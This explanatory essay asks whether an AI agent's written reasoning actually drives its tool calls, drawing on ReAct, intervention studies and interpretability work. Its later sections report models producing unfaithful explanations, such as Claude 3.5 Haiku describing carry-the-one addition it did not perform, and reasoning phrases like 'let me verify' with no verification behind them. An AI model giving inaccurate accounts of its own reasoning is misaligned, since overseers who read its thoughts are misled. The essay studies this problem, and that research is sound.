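# Does an AI agent's written reasoning drive its tool calls? Reasoning text, internal computation and the ReAct pattern

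## How a model writes thoughts and calls tools

A language-model agent is a program that uses a large language model to work on a task over many steps. The model can call tools to search the web, query a database, run code or edit a file, and the program adds the result of each call to the text from which the model continues. Many agents also write a short passage of reasoning before a call, such as "I need the date first, so I will look it up". *ReAct* (Yao, Zhao and colleagues, 2022) named this pattern by combining "reasoning" and "acting".

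Researchers disagree about whether a model's written thought is the reason for the tool call that follows, though readers usually assume it is. The thought may guide the call, or it may describe a choice the network has already made by other means. It may also be working state, like marks on scratch paper, that helps produce the call without necessarily describing anything. Weighing these views requires some knowledge of what happens inside the model while it writes a thought and outside it when it calls a tool.

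### One token at a time

A language model reads and writes text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and produces them one at a time. Each new token takes one forward pass, in which the model turns every input token into a vector (a list of numbers) and sends these vectors through a stack of layers, often several dozen. At each layer, the model updates the vector at each position using information from the vectors at earlier positions, a step called attention, and then does further arithmetic on the result. The vector at a given layer and position is called a hidden state. The model uses the final layer's hidden state at the last position to compute a probability for every token in its vocabulary. The software running the model then picks either the most probable token (greedy decoding) or one at random according to the probabilities (sampling).

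The software then adds the chosen token to the input and runs the model again. If x(1), …, x(n) are the tokens so far, each run computes p(x(n+1) | x(1), …, x(n)). The software stores intermediate values from earlier positions to save time, but these values are determined by the tokens and the model's fixed weights, so running the model again on the same text would reproduce them.

So reasoning text is both an output and an input. The model produces the word "search" in a thought in one pass and reads it in every later pass. This feedback also lengthens the chain of computation. Within a single pass, information can only move upward through a fixed number of layers, but a written token carries a result from the top layer back to the bottom, where another full pass can build on it. *Computation, Not Memory* (Mouseli and Moayedi, 2026) cites several theoretical results showing that intermediate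 tokens extend the serial computation a model of this type can carry out before it answers.

In later passes, attention uses the hidden states at the thought's positions, which can hold information that the layers computed there and that a person reading the words would not see. A thought might therefore help the next action through the meaning of its words or through the extra computation done while the model was writing it. In either case, text and internal computation (the numerical operations that produce each token) cannot be cleanly separated, because each thought results from earlier computation and feeds into what the model computes next.

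### The ReAct loop

Yao and colleagues begin with an ordinary agent. At step t, it receives an observation o(t) from its environment and takes an action a(t) from a set A. It chooses the action using a policy π(a(t) | c(t)), which assigns probabilities to actions given the context. The context is everything the agent has observed and done so far, c(t) = (o(1), a(1), …, o(t−1), a(t−1), o(t)). In their question-answering tasks, A contained three commands for Wikipedia. The first, search[entity], returned the first five sentences of a page, or five similar titles if the page did not exist; lookup[string] returned the next sentence containing the string; and finish[answer] ended the task.

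ReAct enlarges this set to A ∪ L, where L is the space of language. Writing a passage of text now counts as an action too, and an action from L is a thought. It leaves the environment alone and brings back no observation. All it does is lengthen the context:

c(t+1) = (c(t), thought)

An action from A brings something back from outside:

c(t+1) = (c(t), a(t), o(t+1))

This notation doesn't settle whether a thought drives the next action. A thought can affect that action only through the context, and the policy may give it any weight, including none. If π(a | c(t), thought) equals π(a | c(t)) for every action a, the thought doesn't affect the choice of action.

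For the original ReAct experiments, Yao and colleagues showed PaLM-540B, a Google language model, a few worked examples without changing its weights. They used six examples for HotpotQA, a set of questions that require several Wikipedia pages, and three for Fever, a set of claims to check. People had written these examples by doing the tasks and typing out their thoughts along with their actions. The model continued in the same format, so we would expect its thoughts to sound like a person talking through a task, and the resemblance is weak evidence about how it picks its actions.

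In an invented example, someone asks an agent how many days remain until the Harlow Bridge reopens. The agent has one tool that searches the town council's notices and another that returns today's date.

| Line | Content | Producer |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | Thought: I need the reopening date. The council's notices should have it. | Model |
| 2 | Call: search_notices("Harlow Bridge reopening") | Model |
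| 3 | Recognises the call, halts the model, runs the search | Parser |
| 4 | Observation: Harlow Bridge reopens on 14 March after repairs. | Tool |
| 5 | Thought: It reopens on 14 March. To count the days I need today's date. | Model |
| 6 | Call: get_date() | Model |
| 7 | Recognises the call, halts the model, runs the function | Parser |
| 8 | Observation: 2 March | Tool |
| 9 | Thought: From 2 March to 14 March is 12 days. | Model |
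| 10 | Answer: The bridge reopens in 12 days. | Model |

The model writes six of the ten lines, producing thoughts and calls the same way, token by token. Line 2 is just a string that fits a format. The parser, which is ordinary software, scans the output for such strings, runs the matching function and pastes the result into the context. The halt at line 3 matters because a model that continued past line 2 might well write its own observation, since that comes next in this format, and a made-up notice could look as good as a real one.

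### Tool calls and reasoning fields in 2026

Developers have since built the loop into their models and interfaces. OpenAI's *Function calling* describes five steps. An application sends the model a request with a list of tools. The model returns a call containing a tool's name, arguments in JSON (a standard notation for structured data) and an identifier. The application runs the code, sends the output back in a second request, and receives either an answer or more calls. OpenAI puts the tool descriptions into the prompt in a syntax it has trained the model on. The structured call is therefore still a sequence of predicted tokens, and, as in the table, the model writes the call and other software carries it out. A more recent option from OpenAI lets the model write a program that calls the tools, so code can handle the returned data without the model writing a thought between calls.

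Most current agents run on reasoning models, which developers have trained, usually by reinforcement learning, to write long reasoning text before they answer. This text now has its own field in the model's output. DeepSeek's *Thinking Mode* documents an interface that returns reasoning, visible reply and tool calls as three separate fields, and it includes a sample run in which a user asks about tomorrow's weather in Hangzhou. The model writes in the reasoning field that it must get the date first, calls a date function that returns 2026-04-19, and then requests the weather for 2026-04-20.

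DeepSeek lets developers read its models' reasoning, but the largest American AI companies do not. According to *Thinking*, a page of Anthropic's developer documentation, the interface returns either a summary written by a different model or an empty field. It also returns an encrypted copy of the full reasoning, which the application must send back unchanged during a tool loop. OpenAI similarly returns opaque reasoning items, with an optional summary. Outside researchers therefore cannot read or rewrite these models' raw reasoning through the ordinary interfaces, so experiments that edit the text tend to use models with downloadable weights.

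Several recent Claude models also write what Anthropic calls progress updates, which are notes between tool calls on what the model has just found and what it will do next. Anthropic says these are written for the person watching the agent. They come in the same kind of block as reasoning, and under one display setting a developer cannot tell the two apart. In such a system, a sentence that looks like a ReAct thought may be intended as narration for that person.

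Models don't write a thought before every call. Anthropic's *Thinking in tool and multi-turn workflows* shows two versions of a task in which the model must multiply 150 units by $50 and compare the product with average monthly revenue in a database. In the first version, the model writes a thought at the start, calls the calculator, and then calls the database with no new thought. In the second, it writes a new thought after each result. The two calls are the same in both versions. This is an illustration rather than an experiment, but the interface supports both flows. Some Claude models also accept an instruction that forces a tool call, and their response then starts with the call and contains no thinking.

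Whether a model still sees a thought after the action that followed it depends on the chat template, the code that turns a list of messages into the single token sequence the model receives. Templates commonly keep reasoning while a tool loop is running. OpenAI's *How to handle the raw chain of thought in gpt-oss* (2025), written for its downloadable models, tells developers to keep the reasoning as long as the last message was a tool call and to drop it once the model has given a final answer. Hugging Face's *The 4 Things Qwen-3’s Chat Template Teaches Us* describes a similar rule for Qwen3, a family of open models from Alibaba.

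Models differ in whether they keep reasoning from earlier turns, but they have been moving toward keeping it. Claude Opus models from 4.5 onward keep the reasoning from all earlier turns by default, while older ones kept only the current turn's. OpenAI made the same change with GPT-5.6. DeepSeek requires applications to send back a turn's reasoning if that turn included a tool call, and ignores it otherwise. For Qwen 3.6 and 3.8, the hosting company Fireworks AI documents a setting that lets developers choose whether to keep earlier reasoning.

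Mouseli and Moayedi measured how much this matters. Their agent manages a small file system in which some files are locked. Background events announce that a file's lock has flipped without giving its new value, so the agent has to work out the current state from the history, which stays in the prompt. They measured what share of the agent's attempts to move or delete existing files targeted locked ones. With reasoning switched off, the share for Qwen3-8B was 22.8%. With reasoning before each command, it fell to between 1.4% and 2.3%, and keeping the earlier reasoning in the prompt changed it by only 0.5 percentage points, which was statistically indistinguishable from zero. In episodes twice as long, keeping all the earlier reasoning cut the share from 4.6% to 1.7%. It also helped an agent that wrote no reasoning of its own immediately before acting.

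Old notes in such a task go out of date. When a saved note correctly described a file as unlocked but a later event locked it, Qwen3-8B still moved the file in 31 of 75 cases without fresh reasoning and in 21 with it. These are small models in an artificial setting, and an agent on a week-long software project may rely on its notes much more. Still, the results give reason to distinguish writing a new thought from having old thoughts in the prompt.

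### Dependence, faithfulness and tool use

The question of whether an agent's reasoning is "real" can have several meanings, and the answer for the bridge trace can depend on the meaning.

One question is whether the action depends causally on the text, meaning that the action would change if the text changed and everything else stayed the same. Suppose an experimenter replaces line 5 with "It reopens on 14 March. I already know today's date." If the model now skips the call to get_date and answers at once, the call depended on the thought. If it still calls get_date, the question and the notice were enough to prompt the call, and line 5 had little effect on it.

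A thought is faithful to the degree that it reflects the process that produced the action. Readers can judge from the text alone how plausible a thought is, meaning how sensible it sounds, but to judge its faithfulness they have to compare the text with evidence about the process. Yao and colleagues described an advantage of ReAct as letting people read the traces to learn "the decision basis of model actions", but this holds only if the traces are faithful as well as plausible.

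An action can depend on an unfaithful thought, one that leaves out what led the model to write it. For example, the model might write line 1 because the developer's instructions tell the agent to try the notices tool first. Line 1 gives a different reason, that the notices should have the date. Yet the call in line 2 may well depend on line 1, and might become a web search if an experimenter changed the thought to favor one. A thought can also be accurate but have no effect on the action. The model's internal computation may have already determined the call to get_date by the end of line 4, because counting days requires today's date. Line 5 would then be an accurate report, but deleting it would not change the call.

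Even when a tool call runs, its result may not affect what the model writes next. The parser certainly ran the search in line 3, but the model may have already seen the Harlow Bridge announcement in its training data. An experimenter could test whether the result mattered by changing the date in line 4 to 20 March. If the answer changes to 18 days, the model used the search result. If the answer stays at 12, the model didn't use it, even if line 5 appears to discuss it.

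DeepSeek's sample run happens to include a small test of this kind. Its weather function is a dummy that returns cloudy skies and 7 to 13 °C for every city and date. The model reports those figures for Hangzhou and then again for Guangzhou, a subtropical city where April is normally far warmer. The model evidently based its answer on the tool's output rather than on whatever it had learned about the climate of southern China. One run in a manual is only anecdotal evidence, and it doesn't show what role the accompanying thoughts played.

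### Probes, steering and edits to the text

Researchers use probes to find out what a model has computed before it writes anything. A linear probe is a simple classifier that predicts one fact from a hidden state h by computing a score w·h + b. Researchers fit the weights w and the offset b on labeled examples, then test the probe on new ones. In the bridge trace, one could train a probe on the hidden state at the end of line 4, before the thought begins, to predict whether the next call will be get_date. The usual measure of success is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen positive case scores higher than a randomly chosen negative one. An AUROC of 0.5 is no better than guessing, and 1.0 is perfect separation.

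A high AUROC shows that a simple classifier can read the information from the hidden state, but not that the model uses it. Mouseli and Moayedi trace this limit through several earlier studies. The probe may also be detecting something simpler than a decision. If every question containing "how many days" ends in a call to get_date, a probe that detects those words will predict the call very well, even if the model has not yet decided to make it. A low score is also inconclusive, since the model may encode the information in a way that a linear classifier misses.

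Mouseli and Moayedi also took a readout from the model's output. They appended a question about whether a given file was locked and compared the log-probabilities of "locked" and "unlocked" as the next word. This method also measures what the model can report when asked, which may differ from what guides its commands. In their experiments, an accurate readout did not guarantee a safe action.

In steering, the experimenter changes the model's hidden states while it runs by adding a multiple of a chosen vector v, replacing h with h + αv, where α sets the strength. A common choice for v is the average hidden state before a tool call minus the average before a direct answer. If adding v makes the model call tools more often, and adding a random vector of equal length does not, then that direction has a causal influence on the behaviour. It is less certain that the model relies on this direction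 when it isn't being steered, because a large α can take the hidden states outside their usual range, and v may also carry other properties, such as caution or verbosity. In an agent, steering that begins before the thought also changes the thought, so a changed action may come from the vector directly or through the new text. To separate these two effects, the experimenter has to hold the text fixed while steering.

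Editing the text is the most direct test of causal dependence. The experimenter stops the agent just before an action, deletes, shortens, corrupts or replaces the thought, and lets the model continue. Since sampling can yield different actions from the same prompt, the comparison needs either greedy decoding or many repetitions. It also needs controls, because deleting a thought removes several things together: its content, its length and the computation that went with it. Mouseli and Moayedi took 400 saved prompts per model and completed each with five kinds of thought block:

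- an empty block
- the model's own reasoning
- a row of dots with as many dots as that reasoning had tokens
- reasoning the model had written for another episode
- an empty block followed by an accurate table of every file's lock and location

The dots gave the model extra computation and the table gave it the facts, but neither did as well as the model's own reasoning, so neither factor alone explains the reasoning's effect. A more precise version of the method swaps thoughts between two histories that differ in a single fact, so that each thought contradicts the history it is placed in. In this agent, the action followed the thought rather than the history.

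If editing a thought changes the tool call that follows, the action can depend on the written words. The thought may still be unfaithful, because a model can act on a thought that misstates why the model wrote it. A lack of change is harder to interpret, since the model may have worked out the same conclusion from the rest of the context after the experimenter removed it from the thought. An inserted passage may also be one the model would never have written, and the model's response is then better evidence of how it handles unusual input than of how it normally picks a tool.

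## The view that written thoughts guide the action

The most natural reading of an agent's log is that the model writes a thought and then takes the action recommended in it. Yao and colleagues built ReAct on this reading, and they argue for it by citing psychology, the difficulty of choosing actions directly, and the readability of the logs.

### Inner speech and hard choices

Psychologists such as Lev Vygotsky and Alexander Luria proposed that the way people talk to themselves while they work helps them plan and regulate what they do. Yao and colleagues also connect this inner speech with working memory, which keeps information available during a task. In their example, a cook between two steps may remark that everything is cut and the water should be heated, decide to replace missing salt with soy sauce, or realise that making dough will require looking up a recipe. Each remark changes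 what the cook does next. A model's thoughts are supposed to serve similar purposes, such as splitting a goal into parts, picking the useful line out of an observation, tracking progress and changing a plan that has failed.

The analogy explains why someone might try adding thoughts to an agent, but the argument about computation gives a stronger reason to expect them to help. An agent without thoughts has to get from the whole context c to an action a directly, and Yao and colleagues argue that this is hard to learn when the mapping is "highly implicit and requires extensive computation". A thought breaks the step in two. If τ stands for a possible thought, an agent that writes before acting chooses a with probability

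p(a | c) = Σ p(τ | c) · π(a | c, τ), summed over all thoughts τ.

Both parts may be easier than the direct step. In one of the human-written examples, the question asks for the elevation range of an area that the agent can identify only by reading several Wikipedia passages. The last thought ends "so the answer is 1,800 to 7,000 ft", and the final action only has to copy that range. The argument assumes that π responds to τ. (How much a model can work out without writing anything is a separate question, with its own theory.)

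Two runs in the paper's appendix illustrate the idea. Both checked the claim that *Reign Over Me* is an American film made in 2010. An agent that wrote no thoughts searched for the title and then declared the claim supported. The ReAct agent made the same search, wrote that the film came out in 2007, not 2010, and correctly declared the claim refuted. The appendix gives four randomly selected claims, and the two agents reached the same verdict on the other three.

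### Reading the "decision basis"

Yao and colleagues claim that readers can learn the "decision basis" of an agent's actions from its written thoughts. This requires the thoughts to be faithful, a condition the computational argument doesn't need.

The claim remains common. *Domain Adapted Large Language Models for Additive Manufacturing* (2026) describes a ReAct agent's visible reasoning as "providing transparency into the mechanisms used to construct the final answer". *MemRetriever* (2026), which presents an agent that searches long-term memory, credits ReAct and later work with showing that separating reasoning from action can make models more robust and easier to interpret. Some developers now require agents to write their reasoning before they act. In *CausalGame* (2026), a benchmark of causal thinking in games, an instruction before every turn tells the agent to explain what it observed,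 its hypothesis and why it is taking the action, and only then to call a tool. However, the agent could comply by writing a plausible reason for a call it was going to make anyway.

Even a thought that guides the agent may leave much of the choice open. In a test reported in *Agent Explorative Policy Optimization for Multimodal Agentic Reasoning* (2026), researchers kept an agent's reasoning fixed up to its first tool call, sampled 16 continuations, and used a language model to group the resulting calls by intent. The calls fell into more than one group, so the same written reasoning could lead to different kinds of call. The reasoning may have narrowed the options, but a reader could not learn the whole basis of the decision from it.

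### Scores with and without thoughts

The original experiments tested whether thoughts improve results. Yao and colleagues wrote a few ReAct examples for PaLM-540B and made the comparison prompts by deleting parts of them. The actions-only prompt left out the thoughts. The chain-of-thought prompt left out the actions and observations, so the model had to reason from memory. The standard prompt kept only the questions and answers.

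Besides HotpotQA and Fever, the ReAct experiments included two tasks that require longer sequences of actions. ALFWorld is a text game set in a simulated household, where the agent types commands such as "go to fridge 1" to complete jobs like putting a clean knife on a countertop. WebShop is a simulated online store with 1.18 million real products, and the agent has to buy one that matches an instruction.

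| Prompt | HotpotQA (exact match, %) | Fever (accuracy, %) | ALFWorld (success, %, best of six prompts) | WebShop (success, %) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 28.7 | 57.1 | – | – |
| Chain of thought | 29.4 | 56.3 | – | – |
| Actions only | 25.7 | 58.9 | 45 | 30.1 |
| ReAct | 27.4 | 60.9 | 71 | 40.0 |

The last two rows show that thoughts helped the agent only slightly, adding 1.7 points on HotpotQA and 2.0 on Fever. On HotpotQA, ReAct scored lower than chain of thought and even the standard prompt, which used neither thoughts nor Wikipedia. Yao and colleagues had deliberately given the agent a weak search tool. They raised the HotpotQA score to 35.1 by falling back on a majority vote among 21 chain-of-thought answers when ReAct reached no answer within seven steps.

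The gain on ALFWorld was much larger. Yao and colleagues wrote out three example games for each type of task and made six prompts from different ordered pairs of them, then ran each prompt on 134 new games. The table shows the best result of the six for each method, 71% for ReAct and 45% for actions only. ReAct averaged 57%, and its worst prompt, at 48%, beat the best actions-only prompt. When both methods used the same example games, adding thoughts raised the success rate by 33% to 90% in relative terms, and by 62% on average.

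This is good evidence that including thoughts helped PaLM play the game. But the choice of examples also mattered a lot, since ReAct's scores varied by 23 points, almost as much as the 26-point gap between the best prompt with thoughts and the best without. The results across tasks are also slightly at odds with the working-memory analogy. Games with two objects to find and place seem to require keeping track of progress, yet the best score on them was 41% both with thoughts and without.

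On WebShop, the model saw one example and then attempted 500 purchases. One instruction asked for a sixteen-pack of apple cinnamon freeze-dried banana chips for under $50. The actions-only agent opened the first result, an $85 pack of strawberry banana crisps, and bought it, scoring 0.125 out of 1. The ReAct agent wrote a comparison of the first three results, opened the third, selected the apple cinnamon flavour and scored 1. The comparison could have steered the agent away from the first product, but it only partly explains the choice of the third, because in it the agent found fault with all three.

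These results come from an early model, PaLM. *ReAct Prompting*, the code released with the paper, also reports scores for OpenAI's GPT-3, which did better than PaLM on ALFWorld (78.4%) but worse on WebShop (35.8%). That comparison covers only ReAct prompts, so it doesn't show how much the thoughts contributed. *Reflect before Act* (2025) reports 98.51% on ALFWorld and 61% on WebShop for a later method that adds error correction. The 2022 scores matter here mainly because Yao and colleagues closely matched the prompts with and without thoughts.

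### Fewer invented facts, more reasoning errors

Yao and colleagues compared ReAct with chain of thought on HotpotQA by sampling 50 correct and 50 incorrect runs from each method and labeling all 200 by hand. The failures divided as follows.

| Cause of failure | ReAct | Chain of thought |
|---|---|---|
| Hallucinated reasoning or facts | 0% | 56% |
| Reasoning error | 47% | 16% |
| Search returned nothing useful | 23% | – |
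| Answer arguably right but did not match the label | 29% | 28% |

The drop in hallucination, meaning invented content, is mostly evidence about the effect of observations, because both methods write thoughts. ReAct also searches Wikipedia and puts the retrieved text into the context, where the model can copy a date instead of trying to remember it. Testing whether thoughts reduce hallucination would require comparing ReAct with the actions-only agent, which the hand labels do not cover.

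The observations did not make the thoughts reliable either. Among ReAct's correct answers, 6% rested on hallucinated reasoning or facts, compared with 14% for chain of thought. One question asked which of two board games came out first, *San Marco* or *About Time*. The agent instead found a district of Venice called San Marco, wrote that *About Time* is a 2013 film, and concluded that San Marco came out first, which matched the label.

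ReAct failed on 72.6% of questions and chain of thought on 70.6%. If the samples are representative, reasoning errors affected about 34% of all questions with ReAct and 11% with chain of thought. ReAct's higher share of reasoning errors would then reflect more such errors, and not only the absence of hallucinations from shares that must add up to about 100%. Some of the difference may still come from labeling, because a chain-of-thought run that starts from an invented fact counts as a hallucination even if its later reasoning would also have failed.

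Yao and colleagues blame the rigid alternation of thought, action and observation, which gives the model less freedom in how it reasons. They often saw the agent get stuck repeating its earlier thoughts and actions. A person using inner speech to monitor progress would presumably notice the repetition. In these runs, the thoughts were part of the repetition, since a context containing several identical rounds makes another one likely. This is compatible with thoughts guiding actions, but if they do, they can also keep the agent in a loop.

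### Thoughts with less content

One ReAct experiment comes closer to testing the effect of the thoughts' content. Earlier in 2022, Wenlong Huang and colleagues had introduced Inner Monologue, a robot planning method in which the "monologue" consists largely of feedback from the environment. Yao and colleagues imitated this style by rewriting the thoughts in their ALFWorld examples. The new thoughts appeared at almost every step but were limited to the current goal and the subgoal still to complete. They no longer included reasoning about when a subgoal was complete, what the next one should be or where an object was likely to be.

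The best prompt of this kind succeeded in 53% of games, against 71% for ReAct. The averages over six prompts were closer, at 48% and 57%. Both agents wrote thoughts, so simply having text before an action cannot explain the difference. This comparison is the paper's strongest evidence that the content of the thoughts matters. However, the rewritten thoughts were also more frequent and more repetitive, and the experiment does not separate those changes from the loss of content.

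In the appendix, three agents play the same game, in which they have to put a clean knife on a countertop. The ReAct agent listed likely places to look, starting with cabinets, then drawers, then countertops, and visited them in that order. It found a knife at the eleventh stop. The other two agents began with the countertops and found one at their second stop, but neither cleaned it. The actions-only agent tried to use the sink without going there and then cycled through the same few commands. The Inner Monologue-style agent wrote "I need to find a clean knife", picked up the dirty one, put it on a countertop and kept trying to put it there again. The ReAct agent was the only one to write that it should go to the sink next, and the only one to go there.

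The model followed its list past nine unhelpful cabinets and drawers. If it had chosen its route independently of the list, we might expect it to have gone to the countertops early, as the other agents did. This slow search fits the guiding view well, although the list may also have expressed a route the model already favored after seeing examples in which a person checks places one by one. The failed Inner Monologue-style run is not typical of that style, which averaged 59% on games that involve cleaning an object, compared with 39% for ReAct.

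### Editing two thoughts

Yao and colleagues also changed an agent's thoughts directly. In one ALFWorld game, the agent failed after writing a thought with a hallucinated sentence. When a person deleted that sentence at step 17 and added hints to another thought at step 23, the agent acted differently and completed the task. On Google's research blog, Yao and colleagues presented this as a new way for people and machines to collaborate, since correcting a couple of thoughts takes much less work than typing dozens of actions.

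The demonstration shows that an agent's actions can depend on its thoughts, and that a person can correct a mistake by editing those thoughts. The ALFWorld experiments used greedy decoding, so if the demonstration did too, the change in actions was not due to chance in sampling. But the demonstration covers only one game, chosen as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often such an edit would work. It also had no control edit, such as an irrelevant sentence of the same length.

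A further problem is that the hints came from someone who could see where the agent had gone wrong. The agent might have used them equally well if they had appeared in an observation or a user message. The demonstration would then show that the model uses helpful information in its context, which few people doubt. It would be weaker evidence that the thoughts the model writes for itself, which contain only what it can already work out, have a similar effect. Yao and colleagues suggested that editing thoughts could change the model's "internal belief", but they observed only its text and actions and left systematic study to future work.

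A more systematic experiment shows why one success after an edit is not enough evidence. *When Reasoning Helps Action* (2026) examines DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a robot and writes reasoning before it moves. The robot succeeded in 89.0% of trials with correct reasoning, 90.0% with gibberish in its place and 91.0% with no reasoning. The edits did affect its movements. Gripper commands differed from the original run in 18.6% of cases when the reasoning was missing and 22.2% when it was gibberish. So the actions depended on the text to some extent, but correct text brought no detectable benefit. Someone who saw only one edited run, in which the robot moved differently and then succeeded, could easily have wrongly concluded that the edit helped. A robot policy is very different from PaLM in a text game, though, so the result may not carry over.

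### From better scores to meaning

*Can Small Agents Collaborate to Beat a Single Large Language Model?* (2026) provides some of the more persuasive recent evidence for the guiding view, describing cases in which an agent did worse with thinking turned on. In one, the agent worked through a computational problem in its reasoning, reached a confident wrong answer and never called the code tool, which it used correctly with thinking off. In another, the agent started from a strong guess and wrote a search query to confirm it, while the version without thinking sent a neutral query and succeeded in one call. In a third, the agent concluded that an online document was inaccessible but never tried to retrieve it. In each case the mistake in the action matches a mistake in the text, as we would expect if the text guided the agent. However, these are selected cases, and turning thinking on changes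 the amount of computation as well as the text.

Evidence from average performance is mixed. *Demystifying Reinforcement Learning in Agentic Reasoning* (2025) reports that agents that thought longer before acting made fewer tool calls, over 70% of which succeeded, while agents that thought briefly and called tools often had much lower success rates. This is only a correlation, and whatever made some agents better at using tools may also have made them write more. *Thinking Is Not Telling* (2026) describes an intervention that required user-facing agents to write down reasoning before every step. This did not consistently improve results across models including GPT-5 and DeepSeek-V3.1. The finding is compatible with the view that written thoughts guide action, because guidance can be bad or unnecessary, but it undercuts any general argument for that view based on higher scores.

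Even where thoughts clearly raise scores, as on ALFWorld, their meaning may not be the cause. Besides giving PaLM a habit of thinking before acting, the human-written thoughts in the original examples explained the structure of the task by marking where one subgoal ended and the next began. They may also have made each run look more like a record of a competent person at work, which a language model would tend to continue with competent actions, and they gave the model extra tokens over which to compute. *On the Brittle Foundations of ReAct Prompting for Agentic Large Language Models* (2024) reports later prompt experiments and attributes ReAct's performance to the close similarity between the examples and the test tasks rather than to the content of the thoughts.

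Two of PaLM's chain-of-thought answers show how it could imitate a line of reasoning without following it. A human-written example compared two magazines by their starting years: "1844 (Arthur's Magazine) < 1989 (First for Women), so Arthur's Magazine was started first." Asked whether Danny Green or James Worthy is older, PaLM used the same layout to compare their birth years, 1987 and 1961. It correctly marked Green's as larger, but concluded that Green was older and gave that wrong answer. Asked whether Vanderbilt or Emory University came first, it compared 1873 with 1836 in the same way and concluded that Vanderbilt did, but answered Emory, which is right. The Green answer follows from its mistaken text, but the Emory answer contradicts its text, so a reader who took the text as the basis of that decision would have been misled.

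For the guiding view to be true, the actions have to respond to the meaning of the thoughts. If only the thought changes, so that it names a different tool or next step, the agent should tend to change its action to match. Rewording the thought without changing its meaning should usually not change the action, and filler of the same length should not work as well as the thought. These effects also need to appear with thoughts the model would normally write, and often enough to explain its ordinary behaviour. The "decision basis" claim also requires the thoughts to be faithful.

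## The view that written thoughts narrate a decision made elsewhere

Several groups of researchers doubt that the thoughts are faithful. A language model learns from human writing, which is full of people explaining their actions, so it can produce a convincing explanation whether or not it matches the computation behind the output. When an agent writes "I need the date first, so I will look it up", it writes what a person in its place would probably write, and the sentence would sound just as reasonable if the call had a different cause. *One Faithful Pass Over the Cuckoo's Nest* (2026) describes chain of thought as a "verbal product" that a model writes after or alongside its real computation, and that plays at most a small part in reaching the answer.

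Some people who hold this view claim only that the text is an unreliable report of the decision. Others also claim that the agent would have made the same decision without the text, so the text only narrates it. The evidence that the text is unreliable is much stronger than the evidence that it has no effect.

### Parallel computation and linear text

*Chain-of-Thought Is Not Explainability* (Barez, Wu and colleagues, 2025) argues at length against treating reasoning text as an explanation. It estimates that 244 of 1,000 recent papers using chain of thought also present it as a way to interpret the model. The share was higher in some fields where mistakes are serious, at 16 of 42 medical papers and 17 of 27 papers on autonomous systems.

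Barez and colleagues set three conditions for a faithful text. Its steps must be sound, the conclusion must causally depend on them, and the text must include the relevant causes. One can test the causal condition by negating a step and seeing whether the answer changes. The soundness condition is odd, because an accurate account of mistaken reasoning would fail it. The other two are close to what most researchers mean by faithfulness.

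One explanation for unfaithful text is the network's architecture, which runs many computations in parallel in each forward pass but produces text one word at a time. Given 24 ÷ 3, a model may recall the answer as a fact, recognise the multiplication table for 8 and compute the quotient, all in the same pass, but a written solution usually presents a single route. The routes can also be redundant, so if an experimenter removes one, another produces the same answer.

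This is a good reason to expect gaps between the written reasoning and the computation, though Barez and colleagues acknowledge that much of the evidence comes from small models. It also applies mainly within one pass. Across passes, each written step can feed into the next, so the order of the steps on the page is also an order in the computation. The text still hides the parallel work behind each step, but the sequence it gives may be accurate.

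### Imitating the sound of thought

In the position paper *Stop Anthropomorphizing Intermediate Tokens as Reasoning/Thinking Traces!* (2025), Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues at Arizona State University object to the word "thought" and prefer the neutral term "intermediate tokens". They accept that writing such tokens often improves a model's answers. But they object that people who see "hmm" or "wait a minute" assume the model uses the words for the same purpose a person would.

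Part of their argument concerns training. In the usual reinforcement learning for reasoning models, a program checks only the final answer, and training makes whole sequences that end in correct answers more likely. A phrase such as "let me verify that" can therefore become common because it tends to appear in successful sequences, even if the model verifies nothing when it writes it.

Kambhampati and colleagues also criticise DeepSeek for highlighting an "aha moment", in which its R1 model wrote "aha" partway through a problem. They argue that the model has no internal state that could change suddenly, since the forward passes before and after the word differ by only one input token. This argument is too strong. A model might write "aha" because its hidden states already encode a new approach, although the word alone doesn't show whether they do.

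The group's experiments use mazes, where a program can check every step. In *Beyond Semantics*, Valmeekam, Palod and Kambhampati (2025) trained small models from scratch on reasoning traces from A*, a standard algorithm for finding shortest paths. Even models that had seen only correct traces sometimes wrote an invalid trace and then a correct solution. The researchers then swapped the traces so that each maze came with steps for a different one. Models trained on these irrelevant traces solved about as many problems as those trained on correct ones. Accuracy dipped when the training set mixed correct and swapped traces, which suggests that the models benefited from a consistent pattern rather than from the traces' meaning.

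Trace length was also a misleading guide to problem difficulty. When the group gave a maze-trained model an open field with no walls, which A* would solve with very little work, the model often wrote extremely long traces and in many cases filled its context window.

These models had never learned English, so their results may not apply to a model that has learned what "search" or "today's date" means from billions of sentences. Kambhampati and colleagues partly address this by fine-tuning pretrained Llama and Qwen models on question-answering data. Models that learned from incorrect traces paired with correct answers outperformed those that learned from correct traces. But these are experiments on training, so they don't show that a finished model would ignore a change to the text it has just written.

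In a study by the same group, showing people a model's reasoning or a summary of it made them trust answers they could not check themselves more, whether the answers were right or wrong.

Kambhampati and colleagues exclude tool calls and their results from this criticism because these have a meaning outside the model. The agent may still succeed if its thought about the Harlow Bridge is imprecise or irrelevant, but the parser can't run get_date unless that is the name of a real function.

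### Adding 36 and 59

*On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey et al., 2025, Anthropic's Transformer Circuits Thread) uses attribution graphs to trace how Claude 3.5 Haiku adds 36 and 59, which allows an unusually detailed comparison between what the model did and what it wrote about it. To make an attribution graph, researchers break the model's internal activity into features, which are patterns they label by the inputs that trigger them. They then estimate how strongly each feature promotes or suppresses later features and the output.

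The graph shows two main paths:

- One path estimates the size of the sum. A feature for adding something near 57 feeds into a feature for adding a number near 36 to a number near 60, and this activates a feature for sums near 92.
- The other path finds the last digit. A feature for numbers ending in 9 leads to one for adding a number ending in 6 to a number ending in 9, and this activates a feature for sums ending in 5.

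The model combines the two results. Of the numbers that end in 5, the closest to 92 is 95.

Lindsey and colleagues tested the last-digit path by intervening on it in another context. In a citation of volume 36 of the journal *Polymer*, the model predicted the year 1995. It used the same feature to add 36 to 1959, the year before the journal was founded. When the researchers replaced the feature for last digits 6 and 9 with one for 9 and 9, the predicted year changed to 1998, as their interpretation implies.

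They then asked Haiku for the sum in one word, and after it answered 95, they asked how it had got that. It replied, "I added the ones (6+9=15), carried the 1, then added the tens". The graph for the answer in this conversation contained the same two-path features as before. Lindsey and colleagues attribute the mismatch to training, which did not require the model's explanation to match its method. The model learned to explain addition by imitating explanations in its training data, where people carry the one, but it learned to add through adjustments to its weights that favoured whatever produced correct sums.

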